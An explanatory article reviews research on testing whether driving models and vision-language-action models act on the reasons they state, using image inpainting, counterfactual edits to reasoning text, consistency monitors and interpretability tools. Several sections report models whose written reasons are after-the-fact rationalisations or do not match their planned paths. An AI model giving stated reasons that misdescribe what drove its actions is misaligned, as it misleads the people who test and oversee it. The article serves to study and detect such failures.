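An edited image can change a model's decision just because it looks strange. A black rectangle over a pedestrian hides her, but images with such rectangles may never have appeared in the model's training data. Many testers therefore use inpainting, in which an image generator fills the gap with plausible road or pavement. *Explanation-Driven Counterfactual Testing for Faithfulness in Vision-Language Model Explanations* applies the same technique to objects that a model names in its explanation.

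In *What Do They See?*, Panda, Maia and colleagues (2026) used inpainting to remove detected objects, one at a time, from the front-camera images of 210 nuScenes scenes. They then measured how far Alpamayo 1's average planned path moved. Removing a car had the most effect in 78 scenes, a person in 48 and a traffic light in 41. These are roughly the objects one would hope affect the planned path, although in one scene removing a tennis racket had the most effect.

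The ranking of objects depended heavily on chance. When Panda and colleagues repeated the test with different random seeds, only 39.7% of the objects in the top three stayed there. With about 15 objects in a scene, random rankings would give 20% at most, so the rankings weren't entirely random, but a single run can't establish that a car ignored pedestrians or relied heavily on tennis rackets. The paper is also an unpolished preprint, with a placeholder in place of one result.

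Larger edits had larger effects. The most influential object in a scene covered about 38,700 pixels on average, and the next about 13,900. A bus right in front of a car is both important and large, so the size of the effect doesn't show which property produced it. Inpainting an equally large patch of empty road would help separate the effect of importance from that of size.

**Removed objects also leave traces.** After a woman is edited out of an image, her shadow may remain on the road, or a side camera may still show her. Panda and colleagues switched off every camera but the front one, which prevents the side-camera problem but gives the model an input it would rarely get on the road. For a driving model, the most important trace is usually in the ego status. If the human driver had begun to brake before the edited frame, the model still receives the deceleration and may keep braking after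 the pedestrian is removed. The tester would then wrongly conclude that she had no influence on the original decision. Small changes to a model's inputs, as in the probe by Song and colleagues, can show how much it relies on such information.

The behavior of other road users can also show that the woman was there. If the car ahead braked for her, it still brakes in the edited recording.

**A decision can have more than one sufficient cause.** A sound car brakes for a pedestrian and also when the car just in front brakes. When both causes are present, removing either the pedestrian or the front car's brake lights leaves a good reason to brake. The decision doesn't change in either test, so selectivity is zero even though the car responds correctly to both causes. Roelofs and colleagues raise this objection to earlier work that judged each road user's importance by removing one at a time,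 using the example of two pedestrians who block the road together. They asked people to label the causes instead.

Testers can solve this by removing both causes, checking that the car drives on, and then restoring them one at a time. If the car brakes for the woman alone and for the brake lights alone, it responds to each. Every additional cause doubles the number of combinations, but testers can choose simple scenes in which only two or three things could affect the decision.

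**The tested models may differ from those in robotaxis.** Oh and Lee used models with at most 7 billion parameters and gave them three actions to choose from. Alpamayo is a real driving model, but Panda and colleagues ran it on a single still image. Robotaxi companies use different networks, more sensors and separate safety checks, any of which could remove a shortcut or add one. These experiments show that shortcuts can persist in the kinds of model tested and that testers can detect them, but not how often robotaxis rely on shortcuts.

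### Changing one factor while the system drives

All the experiments above were open-loop, so the system could not act on its changed decision. A simulator makes this possible and also solves the problem of traces in the ego status. The tester starts two runs from the same position with the same random numbers, one with a pedestrian and one without. Both runs start while the car is still too far away to have reacted to the pedestrian, so any reaction happens during the test. A third run changes something irrelevant instead, such as the colour of a parked van.

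The runs will diverge after the first different action. If the car brakes in only one run, the car behind it brakes too, and the two scenes then differ in many ways. Comparing the paths point by point would mean little, so it is better to compare outcomes, such as whether the car stopped before the crossing. The tester can repeat the set with the pedestrian at different distances, in the dark, or with a car ahead, and calculate the selectivity for each condition. A car that responds only to brake lights would have a selectivity near 1 when another car brakes for the pedestrian and near 0 when there is no car ahead.

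Simulated pedestrians don't look exactly like real ones, so a car might fail in the simulator and do well on the street, or the reverse. Testers can check a sample of the results on a closed track by driving the same approach with and without a dummy at the kerb. This is slow, but detecting a large effect doesn't take many trials. If a car stops in all 20 runs with the dummy and in none of the 20 without it, chance is not a plausible explanation. But reliably detecting a selectivity of 0.05 would take about 1,500 scenes if the decision changed in around 40% of them anyway.

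A robotaxi company could run such tests far more easily than an outsider could, since it has the software and usually a simulator to run it in. Outsiders could judge the results only if the company published both rates behind each selectivity figure, the number of scenes, and how often the decision changed when the testers edited nothing.

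## Whether the reasons a system states are the reasons it acts on

Reading a car's stated reasons is much easier than editing pedestrians out of its camera images. At a crossing, a vision-language-action (VLA) model might write "slow down because a pedestrian is entering the crossing" and then plan a path that slows down. That sentence explains the braking only if the path depends on the text and the text matches the scene. Either condition can fail while the other holds. The model might describe the pedestrian correctly but plan its path without using the description, or it might wrongly describe the road as clear and plan a path that follows that description.

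### How the text reaches the path

AutoVLA, one of the VLA models researchers have tested for this, produces its reasoning and its path as one sequence of tokens. Its vocabulary includes tokens for words and for short movements of the car, and it chooses each token using the images and all the earlier tokens. In Alpamayo, the separate action expert can use the images directly, without going through the text. ORION's language model sends the planner a "planning token", which is a list of numbers, instead of the words it wrote.

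None of these designs forces the path to depend on the text. Zhang, Shum and Breckon (2026), in *Commit2Drive*, explain why ordinary training doesn't either. Each recorded scene comes with one decision, which the scene already determines, and with text that matches it. A planner that works out the path from the scene alone can therefore fit the recordings perfectly, and so can one that follows the text. The two differ only when the text doesn't match the scene, and the recordings contain no such cases. Tang and colleagues warn that the text may then be an after-the-fact rationalisation, which looks like reasoning although a separate component produced the path.

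### Changing the words

The way to find out is to supply the missing cases. Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*, let four models write their reasoning, edited it, and had each model plan a path from the edited text with the same images. The models were AutoVLA, ORION and two versions of Alpamayo, R1 and 1.5. The scenes came from DriveLM (799 nuScenes scenes with added language annotations) and from NVIDIA's PhysicalAI-AV collection (349 driving events). There were five kinds of edit:

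- Deletion removed the text.
- Filler replaced it with the same number of meaningless tokens.
- Swap put in the decision from a different scene.
- Mistake had a language model rewrite the decision, for example from nudging left around a truck to nudging right.
- Negation denied the decision with a fixed template, so that a sentence about stopping for a pedestrian became one about a clear path.

Any rewording might move the path a little, so Manalu and colleagues also paraphrased each text without changing its meaning. They measured how far, on average, each edit moved the path from the one produced by the original text, then subtracted how far the paraphrase moved it. For scale, they blanked the cameras, which moved the paths by 2.4 to 3.3 metres on average. The table gives each edit's effect as a share of the blanking effect, calculated from their average displacements.

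| Model and scenes | Deletion | Filler | Swap | Mistake | Negation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoVLA, DriveLM | 19% | 17% | 1% | 8% | 1% |
| AutoVLA, PhysicalAI-AV | 26% | 17% | 4% | 10% | 1% |
| ORION, DriveLM | 7% | 8% | 1% | −1% | 4% |
| Alpamayo-R1, PhysicalAI-AV | 7% | 1% | 2% | 15% | 3% |
| Alpamayo-1.5, PhysicalAI-AV | 0% | 3% | 14% | 19% | 18% |

AutoVLA's path moved more when the text was missing or meaningless than when it contained the wrong decision. An empty or garbled text is an unusual input and might disturb the path for that reason alone, so this result doesn't show that AutoVLA used the content of the text. Alpamayo-1.5 was the only model that responded to all three changes of meaning, yet deleting its text moved the path no more than a paraphrase did. The likely explanation is that the images already contain what the text would have added, so the text affects the path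 only when it contradicts them.

The percentages are easy to misread because blanking the cameras removes the road, the traffic and everything else. Even a path that followed the text perfectly would usually move much less than it does when the cameras are blanked. For example, changing a one-metre nudge to the left into a one-metre nudge to the right should move the end of the path by two metres. In Alpamayo-1.5, the mistake edit moved the end of the path by an average of 2.09 metres more than the paraphrase did, which is a large shift on a real road. The average doesn't show how often the path moved in the direction the new text called for.

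A car can drive well even if editing its stated reasons has little effect on its actions. If someone replaces "stop for the pedestrian" with "the path is clear", a car that follows the new text will hit the pedestrian. A planner that relies on its cameras over the false text is safer, but then its text is a poor guide to why it stopped.

### Left and right

Manalu and colleagues also took the scenes where a model's unedited text stated a leftward or rightward manoeuvre and checked whether the planned path ended on that side. AutoVLA's path did so in 187 of 202 DriveLM scenes and 66 of 74 PhysicalAI-AV scenes. Alpamayo's path did so no more often than chance, in 71 of 155 scenes for version 1.5 and 59 of 121 for R1.

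AutoVLA did well here even though its path hardly responded to a changed decision. This may be because AutoVLA also receives a driving instruction as input. An instruction to turn left can produce both the word "left" and a path to the left without either affecting the other.

The Alpamayo result is harder to interpret, because the endpoint of a path depends on the road as well as the manoeuvre. A car that follows a bend of radius *R* for a distance *s* ends up about *s*²/(2*R*) to the side. Alpamayo plans 6.4 seconds ahead, which is 64 metres at 10 metres a second, so even a gentle bend with a radius of 500 metres moves the endpoint 4.1 metres sideways. A car might move one metre sideways to pass a parked truck, and it may be back in the middle of its lane before the path ends.

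*Drive the Thoughts* (Yu, Feng and Elbaum, 2026) reports a case in which an endpoint measure would have wrongly counted a car's path as contradicting the stated plan. Alpamayo 1.5's text stated that the car would nudge left because of a rubbish bin, but the path ended 6.58 metres to the right because the lane curved right. Relative to the centre of the lane, the car moved from 0.96 metres right to 0.54 metres left, which matches the stated nudge.

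Road curvature probably doesn't explain the whole result. If bends to the left and right are about equally common, they should roughly cancel out in the median, and one-metre nudges would still leave the "left" and "right" paths about two metres apart. The median gap for Alpamayo-1.5 was 0.01 metres. This estimate is rough because it comes from only 155 scenes, but repeating the count with positions measured from the lane centre would settle whether curvature explains the result.

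Until then, the edits are better evidence about Alpamayo 1.5 than the endpoints, and they suggest that its text has some influence. Yu and colleagues cite another study, VLADriveBench, which intervened on the text in a simulator and found that Alpamayo 1.5's reasoning affected its actions and that ORION's did not.

### Removing the object that the text names

To test whether the models' written reasoning changes with the scene, Manalu and colleagues removed the object each model had given as its reason. They located the object in every camera view, checked the outlines by hand and inpainted the gap. They chose a removal tool that also erases shadows and reflections, after five people rated its results 4.61 out of 5 on average, against 3.65 for the next best. The test covered 157 objects for Alpamayo-1.5, 164 for Alpamayo-R1 and 104 for AutoVLA. Each model then wrote new reasoning and planned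 a new path from the edited images.

The new text never treated the removed object as still there. But the path did not always match the manoeuvre in the new text. In one example, Alpamayo-1.5's text changed from nudging right around a stopped truck to nudging left because a vehicle was entering from the right, while its path stayed about the same. Manalu and colleagues give examples of such mismatches but don't count them.

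This result is encouraging about the text, but the test is easy to pass, because a model that merely captions its images would also stop mentioning a truck that was no longer in them. The test started from objects the text had named, so it could not reveal causes the text had left out. It also lacked a control edit, and the car's recent motion may still have reflected the removed object.

### When fog changes both the words and the path

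A much larger experiment appears to show that the stated reason and the path are closely linked. Priyadershi and Frtunikj (2026), in *Lost in Fog*, ran Alpamayo-R1 on 1,996 driving scenes, then repeated each scene with eight kinds of degraded image, including noise, darkness, glare and fog. They reset the random seed each time so that the outputs would not differ by chance. The stated reason changed in 34% of the 15,968 comparisons, and in those cases the path moved 5.3 times as far on average as when the reason stayed the same.

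The two averages behind this ratio, 21.8 and 4.1 metres, are lengths of the combined difference over all 64 points of the path, so they are larger than the typical shift of a single point. If every point moved by the same amount, 21.8 metres would mean a shift of 2.7 metres per point (dividing by √64), and 4.1 metres would mean half a metre.

The correlation doesn't show that the changed words altered the path. If fog hides the car ahead, the text may stop mentioning the car and the path may stop keeping its distance because both come from the same degraded images. This could account for the whole effect. For example, if the degraded images seriously disrupted the model's internal representation of the scene in 30% of cases, the text and path could change together in those cases even if the words never influenced the path.

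| Representation of the scene | Share of cases | Chance that the text changes | Path difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disrupted | 30% | 90% | 27 m |
| Intact | 70% | 10% | 3 m |

The text would then change in 34% of cases. The average path difference would be about 22 metres when the text changed and 4 metres when it didn't, almost exactly as in the experiment. Priyadershi and Frtunikj describe the link as correlational and suggest shared representations as a possible explanation.

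They also prevented Alpamayo-R1 from writing its reasons, and its path error rose from 2.01 to 2.31 metres on clean images. Producing text therefore seems to help the model plan, but the benefit may not come from what the text says, since the extra tokens also give the model more computation before it plans. In Manalu and colleagues' test of the same model, replacing the reasons with meaningless filler of the same length moved the path hardly more than paraphrasing them did, while deleting them moved it noticeably. Filler contains no information about the scene, so some of the benefit may come from having any text at all.

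A changed reason can still be a useful warning of an unsafe path, even if the reason doesn't cause the path. Priyadershi and Frtunikj counted a path as unsafe if its combined difference was over 5 metres, a strict threshold equivalent to a shift of about 0.6 metres at every point. With light noise, a changed reason flagged 79% of unsafe paths and 4% of the others. With the heaviest noise, it flagged 63% of unsafe paths and 27% of the others, because the model kept writing fluent reasons as its path deteriorated.

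A car in real fog has no clear image of the same moment for comparison. Priyadershi and Frtunikj suggest watching for sudden changes in the text from one moment to the next, but they have not tested this. Such an alarm would also miss a shortcut that works the same way in every frame. For example, a car that responds only to brake lights would drive on past the woman without any sudden change in its path or explanation.

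### Training the words and the path to agree

If training allows the text to differ from the path, the obvious remedy is to reward agreement between them. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?* (Foutter, Cercola and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes functional reasoning, which improves the driving, from faithful reasoning, which reflects how the model chose its action. It compares Alpamayo before and after reinforcement learning in 200 scenes. The path often improved even where the text stayed the same or got worse.

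They then trained a driving model of their own to write a scene description, a justification and a short decision such as "yield", followed by a path. A second model, which they named Pinocchio, checked five links in this chain:

- whether the description matches the images
- whether the justification follows from the description
- whether the decision follows from the justification
- whether the path carries out the decision
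- whether the path fits the justification.

During reinforcement learning, the driving model earned a reward for matching the recorded path and for passing Pinocchio's checks. Its training data came from the United States. These are the results on about 20,000 scenes from Germany:

| What the reward included | Path error | Outputs judged consistent overall |
|---|---|---|
| No reinforcement learning | 6.12 m | 27.7% |
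| Path accuracy | 4.17 m | 43.4% |
| Agreement with reference reasoning | 4.28 m | 57.5% |
| Path accuracy and Pinocchio's checks | 4.32 m | 61.4% |

Compared with training for path accuracy alone, Pinocchio raised consistency by 18 points and path error by about 4%. Its consistency was only four points higher than that of training with the reward for reference reasoning.

In this experiment, Google's Gemini model both labelled the examples that trained Pinocchio and judged the results in the table, so the driving model may partly have learned to produce whatever Gemini accepts. This concern is less serious because Gemini agreed with the majority of four human annotators on 87% to 95% of the links they checked.

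Foutter and colleagues also added hazards such as fires and falling cyclists to 66 scenes. Their model handled the hazard properly in both its text and its path in 7.6% of responses, compared with 4.6% for Alpamayo-1.5. That is about five scenes against three, so the difference is too small to mean much, and both models did poorly.

A model whose path really comes from its text will pass all of these checks, but so can a model that computes its path some other way and writes text to match. Ruling this out would require changing the stated decision, seeing the path change with it, and confirming that the images can't affect the action by any other route. Taken literally, that standard is too strict for a car. The word "yield" doesn't specify where the other person is or how hard to brake, so the planner still needs the images. A more sensible aim is for the stated decision to determine the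 manoeuvre and the images to determine how the car carries it out.

### Checking each plan on the road

A monitor can compare the system's stated reasons with the car's path during driving and raise an alarm when they don't match. To test this, Yu and colleagues collected 150 pairs of text and path from Alpamayo 1.5 in a simulator. They first judged whether each text was accurate, safe and logical. A third of the texts failed, most of them because the images didn't support the claims. In one, the stated reason was a car ahead, but that car was in the next lane. Of the texts about keeping in lane, 61 of 75 passed, compared with 16 of 42 about changing lanes.

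Among the 100 reliable texts, annotators found 26 whose path did not match the stated manoeuvre. Yu and colleagues then had language models look for these mismatches. Given only the path's coordinates, the best model, Claude Opus 5.5, found 18 of the 26 and raised 15 false alarms. When it was also given the car's position relative to its lane, it found 21 and raised 4 false alarms. Many of the errors it made with coordinates alone came from bends that looked like lane changes, which also affect the endpoint measure.

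| Annotators' judgement of the path | Doesn't match the text | Matches the text |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe | 7 | 2 |
| Safe | 19 | 72 |

Mismatched paths were unsafe more often than the others (27% against 3%). The best monitor flagged all seven of the unsafe mismatches, but it also flagged 18 of the 91 safe paths, many of which differed harmlessly from the text. The car makes a new plan ten times a second, so at that rate it would get about two unnecessary alarms every second.

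With a smaller language model as the judge, requiring two alarms in a row raised the share of correct alarms from 58% to 88%, but lowered the share of mismatches the monitor caught from 88% to 60%. Speed is another problem. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, the second most accurate judge, typically took 3.75 seconds, during which a car at 10 metres a second travels nearly 40 metres. A specialised model answered in about a tenth of a second, but nearly half its alarms were false. All these figures also assume that someone has already discarded the unreliable texts, which people did by hand in this study.

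### Binding the path to a decision

Zhang, Shum and Breckon's system, Commit2Drive, addresses the cause of the problem, which is that the recordings never show the same scene with a different decision. The model outputs one of four decisions (stop, slow down, keep speed or accelerate) with a target, such as the speed to reach. A fixed rule can classify any three-second path as one of these decisions. For example, a path counts as a stop if the final speed is below 0.5 metres a second, and as slowing down if the speed falls by more than 1 metre a second.

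For each recorded scene, software then creates paths for the decisions the expert driver didn't make. It keeps the expert's route and changes the speed along it. It discards any path that would hit another road user or break certain traffic rules, such as accelerating at a red light. The planner has to produce a different path for each remaining decision in the same scene, so it can no longer succeed by ignoring the decision.

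On recorded test scenes, Commit2Drive's stated decision differed from its planned path in 0.4% of frames, compared with 66.4% for MindDrive, the model it builds on. In closed-loop driving on ten routes, the figure for Commit2Drive was 1.8%. When Zhang and colleagues forced a different decision, Commit2Drive's path followed it in at least 99% of frames, while MindDrive's did so in 27% to 30%. This test provides much stronger evidence than agreement alone, because it shows that changing Commit2Drive's decision changes its path. Without the extra paths in training, the mismatch rose from 2% to 25%.

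Making a system's path follow its stated decision is an improvement only if the decision is good. When MindDrive's stated decision and path conflicted on the recorded scenes, the decision was wrong in 71% of cases and the path in only 13%, so forcing MindDrive to follow its stated decisions would have made it drive worse. Commit2Drive avoids this problem by training its decisions on what the expert did next. It completed 55.9% of the test routes successfully, compared with 46.6% for MindDrive on the same equipment.

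However, the guarantee covers speed but not steering, and it is a learned tendency that nothing enforces while the car drives. It also applies to each plan separately. The car replans constantly, and what it did over the next three seconds differed from the stated decision in 52.4% of frames, so a passenger who read "keep speed" on a screen would often feel the car do something else.

### When words and path agree on the wrong reason

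Commit2Drive binds the path to the stated action, "slow down", but the stated reason, "because of the pedestrian", matters more for finding shortcuts. A car's path could always follow its text while the text depends on the brake lights ahead. When the lights are on, such a car would write that it is slowing down and name the most important object in view as the reason. When there are no brake lights, it would write that the road is clear.

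| Test at the crossing | What the car writes | What the car does |
|---|---|---|
| Leave the scene unchanged | Slow down for the pedestrian | Slows down |
| Force the text to "keep speed" | Keep speed | Keeps its speed |
| Remove the pedestrian, leave the brake lights on | Slow down for the car ahead | Slows down |
| Remove the brake lights, leave the pedestrian | Keep speed, the road is clear | Drives on |

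The text and the path agree in every row, so a consistency monitor would never raise an alarm. The second row shows that the path depends on the text, and the third shows that the text depends on what is in the images. Only the last row shows that the pedestrian was never the reason for braking. Yu and colleagues give less contrived examples of unsafe paths that matched their text. These were 2 of the 9 unsafe paths in the table above and 5 of the 15 they collected separately from hazardous scenes.

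A mismatch between a car's text and its path is more informative than a match. If the text describes a stop but the path accelerates, the text is not a correct account of the path. If they match, the reason may be true, or the text and the path may share a cause, or the text may control the path but be wrong about the scene. An incomplete reason can still be true. A driver who says she slowed for a pedestrian has told the truth even if the wet road also made her slow down, and one sentence from a car can't list everything that affected its speed.

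The text is still useful to a tester because it is a specific claim that an experiment can refute. "Slow down because a pedestrian is entering the crossing" implies that the car would not slow down as much if the pedestrian were gone and nothing else required it. It also implies that the car would slow down for her even with no other car in sight. Testers can check both by editing the images. Without the text, they would have to guess which of the dozens of objects in the scene to edit first.

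## Looking inside the network

Testers can find specific things to check in a car's neural network, as well as in its stated reasons. The network turns an image into a decision through many layers of numbers, called activations, which anyone with the software can record. A heat map colours each part of an image by how much it contributed to the decision. A probe is a small classifier that tries to detect a concept, such as whether there is a pedestrian, from the activations. An activation intervention changes the activations while the network runs, to test whether the decision changes.

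### The horse classifier and the source tag

In *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019) used heat maps to find a shortcut in a well-known set of 9,963 photographs. They compared a neural network with an older design, a Fisher vector classifier. Both had learned from this set to recognise horses, cars and 18 other kinds of object, and both were very accurate on held-out photographs.

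Their heat maps came from layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which starts with the classifier's score for "horse" and divides it up, working backwards towards the pixels. Each unit *j* passes its share of the score, *Rⱼ*, back to the units that feed it, in proportion to what each contributed:

*Rᵢ* = Σⱼ (*zᵢⱼ* / Σᵢ *zᵢⱼ*) *Rⱼ*,

where *zᵢⱼ* is the contribution of unit *i* to unit *j*. If a unit has a share of 4, and its two inputs contributed 6 and 2, they receive 3 and 1. The pixels' shares add up to the original score.

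For one photograph of a horse, the neural network's map highlighted the horse and its rider. The Fisher vector classifier's map highlighted the lower left corner, where a line of text credited the photograph's source. About a fifth of the horse photographs had such text, and photographs in the other classes rarely did.

It would take far too long to check every map by eye, so Lapuschkin and colleagues sorted them automatically:

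1. They made an LRP map for each horse photograph.
2. They shrank the maps to the same small size.
3. They grouped similar maps using spectral clustering, which works from the eigenvalues of a matrix of similarities between maps.
4. They looked for a large jump between successive eigenvalues, a sign of well-separated clusters, and inspected those clusters.

The horse maps fell into four clusters. In one, the classifier had used the horse and rider, and in another it had used hurdles and other riding equipment. In the other two it had used a source tag, with upright photographs in one cluster and wide ones in the other. Software sorted the maps, but a person had to recognise that a source tag is a poor basis for identifying a horse.

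Finally, they tested the suspicion by changing the photographs. Cutting out the tag greatly weakened the Fisher vector classifier's "horse" decision but barely changed the neural network's. When they pasted a tag onto a photograph of a Ferrari, the Fisher vector classifier's answer changed from "car" to "horse". This is much stronger evidence than the maps because it shows that the tag alone could produce the decision.

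The neural network also relied on a shortcut, using padding in the photographs to recognise aeroplanes. Software had added the padding to make the photographs square, and around aeroplanes it was mostly plain blue. Lapuschkin and colleagues missed this shortcut when they inspected maps for all 20 classes by eye, but the clustering revealed it. Changing the padding strongly affected the network's output.

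Clustering works best when a shortcut is in an unexpected part of the image. If a car responded only to brake lights, its maps would highlight the lights of the car ahead, which any sensible driver also looks at. To detect the shortcut, an inspector would have to notice that the maps never highlighted pedestrians.

### Maps that barely depend on the network

A heat map can look convincing without reflecting anything the network has learned. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers, one layer at a time, starting from the output. This destroys what the network has learned, so a map that explains the network's decisions should change completely.

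| Type of heat map | What happened when the weights became random |
|---|---|
| Gradient (how much a small change in each pixel changes the score) | Changed substantially |
| GradCAM | Changed substantially |
| Guided Backpropagation | Stayed almost the same |
| Guided GradCAM | Stayed almost the same |
| Gradient multiplied by the input | Still showed the object's outline, but no longer which pixels counted for or against the decision |
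| Integrated gradients | As above |

Another test used networks trained on randomly shuffled labels. These networks memorised the labels of over 95% of their training pictures but could only guess on new ones. Guided Backpropagation still highlighted plausible parts of the pictures. Its maps resembled the output of an edge detector, a simple program that traces outlines without using a network.

The horse study is open to the same suspicion, since in some common networks one version of LRP is equivalent to multiplying the gradient by the input. But cutting and pasting the tag confirmed the study's conclusion independently of the maps.

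*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) argued that the results of the randomisation test depend on the task. It used pictures of two objects, only one of which determined the label. The gradient and Guided Backpropagation both highlighted the correct object, and their maps looked different from those of a random network. A method that fails the 2018 test may therefore still work on some tasks, but an inspector can't tell by looking at a map whether the method works on the task at hand.

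### Shortcuts that nobody suspects

Lapuschkin and colleagues found a shortcut they were not looking for, but inspectors can't count on doing the same. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) trained networks with known shortcuts and tested whether explanations exposed them. One network estimated bone age from hand X-rays. In its training data, every X-ray of a child before puberty had a hospital tag.

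They confirmed the shortcut by adding the tag to X-rays the network had put in other age groups. They counted the network as relying on the tag if it switched more than 85% of these X-rays to "pre-puberty", and as sound only if it switched fewer than 10%. They then measured how similar the two networks' heat maps were, on a scale where 0.2 to 0.4 is weak and above 0.75 is high.

| Maps compared | Gradient | Guided Backpropagation |
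|---|---|---|
| Shortcut network on tagged X-rays, and an ideal map showing only the tag | 0.65 | 0.81 |
| Sound network on tagged X-rays, and the same ideal map | 0.56 | 0.61 |
| Shortcut network and sound network, both on X-rays without tags | 0.37 | 0.75 |

The first row is encouraging for an inspector who already suspects the tag and looks at tagged X-rays. The second shows that the maps can raise false alarms, because they also highlighted the tag when the network ignored it. The third applies to an inspector with only untagged X-rays. With Guided Backpropagation, the two networks' maps looked much alike. The gradient maps differed more, but an inspector normally has no shortcut-free copy of the network for comparison, and a difference would not reveal that a tag was responsible. When the shortcut was a blurred background, the heat maps did badly even for someone who knew about it.

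In a separate experiment, 200 people rated whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). About half had trained a machine-learning model before. These are the median ratings for classifiers that relied on a shortcut:

| Explanation shown | Not warned about possible shortcuts | Warned |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 4 |
| Heat map (SmoothGrad) | 3 | 3 |
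| Influential training pictures | 3 | 3 |
| Importance of named concepts (TCAV) | 3 | 2 |

Only people who had been warned and had seen the concept scores rejected the classifier. TCAV measures how much a decision depends on a concept that the user supplies, so someone has to think of the shortcut before TCAV can detect it. The heat maps still had some use. People who saw them without having been warned gave sound classifiers a median rating of 4, one point more than they gave the bad ones.

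*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) disputes the pessimistic conclusion and argues that some explanations may reveal unknown shortcuts. The horse study partly supports this, since the researchers didn't need to suspect the source tag to find it. They found it because some of the photographs had the tag and they examined the maps for every photograph. This is a reason to make maps of a driving network for a large and varied set of recordings, including many with a pedestrian and no car ahead.

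### Training a network to produce better maps

If a heat map highlights the wrong thing, one possible fix is to train the network until the map highlights the right one. In *Right for the Wrong Reasons?*, Dembinsky, Lucieri and Dengel (2026) tested whether this stops the network from relying on the shortcut. They put small pictures of clothing on photographic backgrounds and added either a coloured square in the corner, a background that matched the type of clothing, or a tint over the whole picture as the shortcut. In the strongest version, the shortcut matched the clothing in 95% of training pictures.

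They measured three properties that are easy to confuse:

- **Plausibility** is how much of the heat map falls on the clothing, where a person would expect it.
- **Robustness** is how accurate the network remains when the shortcut no longer matches the clothing.
- **Fidelity** is how well the map predicts the network's behaviour. If the map is faithful, hiding the parts it marks as most important should change the output soonest and most.

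Rewarding the network for maps concentrated on the clothing increased the share of the map that fell there by up to 14 percentage points on average, but improved accuracy without the shortcut by at most 1.6 points. Training on extra pictures that showed only the clothing worked better, with average gains of up to 4.8 points. This helped most with squares and backgrounds, which the researchers could remove without touching the clothing, and less with the tint, which also covered the clothing.

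Better behaviour did not guarantee more faithful maps either. With the strongest background shortcut, the clothing-only pictures made one network more accurate and more reliant on the clothing, yet fidelity fell for all six types of explanation tested. Conversely, a network that relies on the coloured square can have a highly faithful map, which highlights the square. Such a map is useful for finding shortcuts because it is implausible.

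The robustness gains are probably somewhat inflated, because Dembinsky and colleagues chose the strength of each training method using its accuracy on the same shortcut-free test whose results they reported. The pictures are also much simpler than street scenes. But the experiment shows that a developer can't prove a network decides sensibly by presenting sensible heat maps, especially if training rewarded those maps.

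### When measures of faithfulness disagree

Fidelity, which many researchers call faithfulness, has several definitions. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026) prove in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* that common definitions can rank the same two explanations in opposite orders. One of these, sufficiency, is whether the model's score stays high when only the features named in the explanation are kept. Another, comprehensiveness, is whether the score falls when those features are removed.

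Suppose a car's score for braking is 0.95 when there is a distant pedestrian, the car ahead has its brake lights on, and the gap to that car is short. The score is 0.60 with only the pedestrian, 0.20 with only the brake lights, 0.90 with the brake lights and the short gap, and 0.65 with the pedestrian and the short gap.

| Explanation | Score with only this feature kept | Score with only this feature removed |
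|---|---|---|
| "The pedestrian" | 0.60 | 0.90 |
| "The brake lights" | 0.20 | 0.65 |

"The pedestrian" is the better explanation by sufficiency, because she alone produces the higher score, but "the brake lights" is better by comprehensiveness, because removing them lowers the score more. Both measurements are correct. Shanklin and colleagues argue that faithfulness is an incomplete requirement until someone specifies what the explanation claims, and that the explanation's purpose should help determine this. They apply the idea to lending in the United States, where lenders must give the principal reasons for refusing a loan. Their argument is conceptual, so it doesn't show how often the measures conflict in practice.

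A tester at the crossing wants to know whether the car would brake for the pedestrian if there were no car ahead, so sufficiency is the more relevant measure. However, keeping only one feature of a street scene can produce a very strange picture.

The methods that produce the maps disagree as well. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, cite a comparison of six methods on four tasks in which the median rank correlation between explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. They trace such disagreements to assumptions that users rarely see. Integrated gradients, for example, gives each pixel the importance

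(*xᵢ* − *x′ᵢ*) × (average gradient between *x′* and *x*),

where *x* is the image and *x′* is a reference image that stands for the absence of information. A common choice for *x′* is all zeros, which usually means a black image. Any black pixel then has *xᵢ* − *x′ᵢ* = 0 and receives no importance, whatever the network does with it. A pedestrian's black coat would be missing from the map even if the car had braked because of it.

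### Reading a concept from the activations

Probes are more specific than heat maps, which show where in an image a network detected something but not what it detected. In *Probing Visual Concepts in Lightweight Vision-Language Models for Automated Driving*, Theodoridis, Mohandas and colleagues (2026) used a driving simulator to make sets of images that were identical except for one concept, such as whether there was a pedestrian or which way she was facing. They placed the objects 5 to 50 metres away and ran the images through six small vision-language models, one of which had extra training on driving.

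At each layer, they trained a probe that computes its answer as a weighted sum of the activations. They trained most of the probes on 400 images per answer and tested them on 50 per answer from a different simulated town. Matched images matter because, in ordinary recordings, a "pedestrian" probe could succeed by detecting the brake lights that usually accompany pedestrians.

Probes detected a pedestrian almost perfectly from 5 to 20 metres, but less well from 30 to 50. This drop in accuracy is worrying because a car travelling at 50 kilometres an hour needs about 28 metres to stop, assuming one second to react and braking at 7 metres per second squared.

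The direction the pedestrian was facing was much harder to read, even close up. The layers that process the image retained some of this information at 5 metres, but the language layers did not turn it into a clear signal. The driving-trained model had broadly the same pattern. When a probe fails, the information may still be present in a form that a weighted sum can't extract.

### Readable but unused

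A successful probe doesn't prove that the network uses the concept. Suppose a layer contains two numbers, *p* for the pedestrian and *b* for brake lights, and the car's braking score is

0 × *p* + 1 × *b*.

A probe can read *p* with perfect accuracy even if the car doesn't use it. If *p* and *b* always rise together, recording more scenes won't reveal this, because the score rises with both. A tester has to change *p* while holding *b* fixed. The score then stays the same, which shows that this output doesn't depend on *p*.

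Theodoridis and colleagues found a similar gap in real models. In some cases a probe could read the right answer from a model's activations, but the model still answered wrongly. They call this a cognitive failure. In a perceptual failure, the probe can't find the information either. The distinction helps an engineer decide what to repair. A car that fails to detect a pedestrian may need better vision, but if it detects her and drives on, the engineer needs to change how it acts on what it detects.

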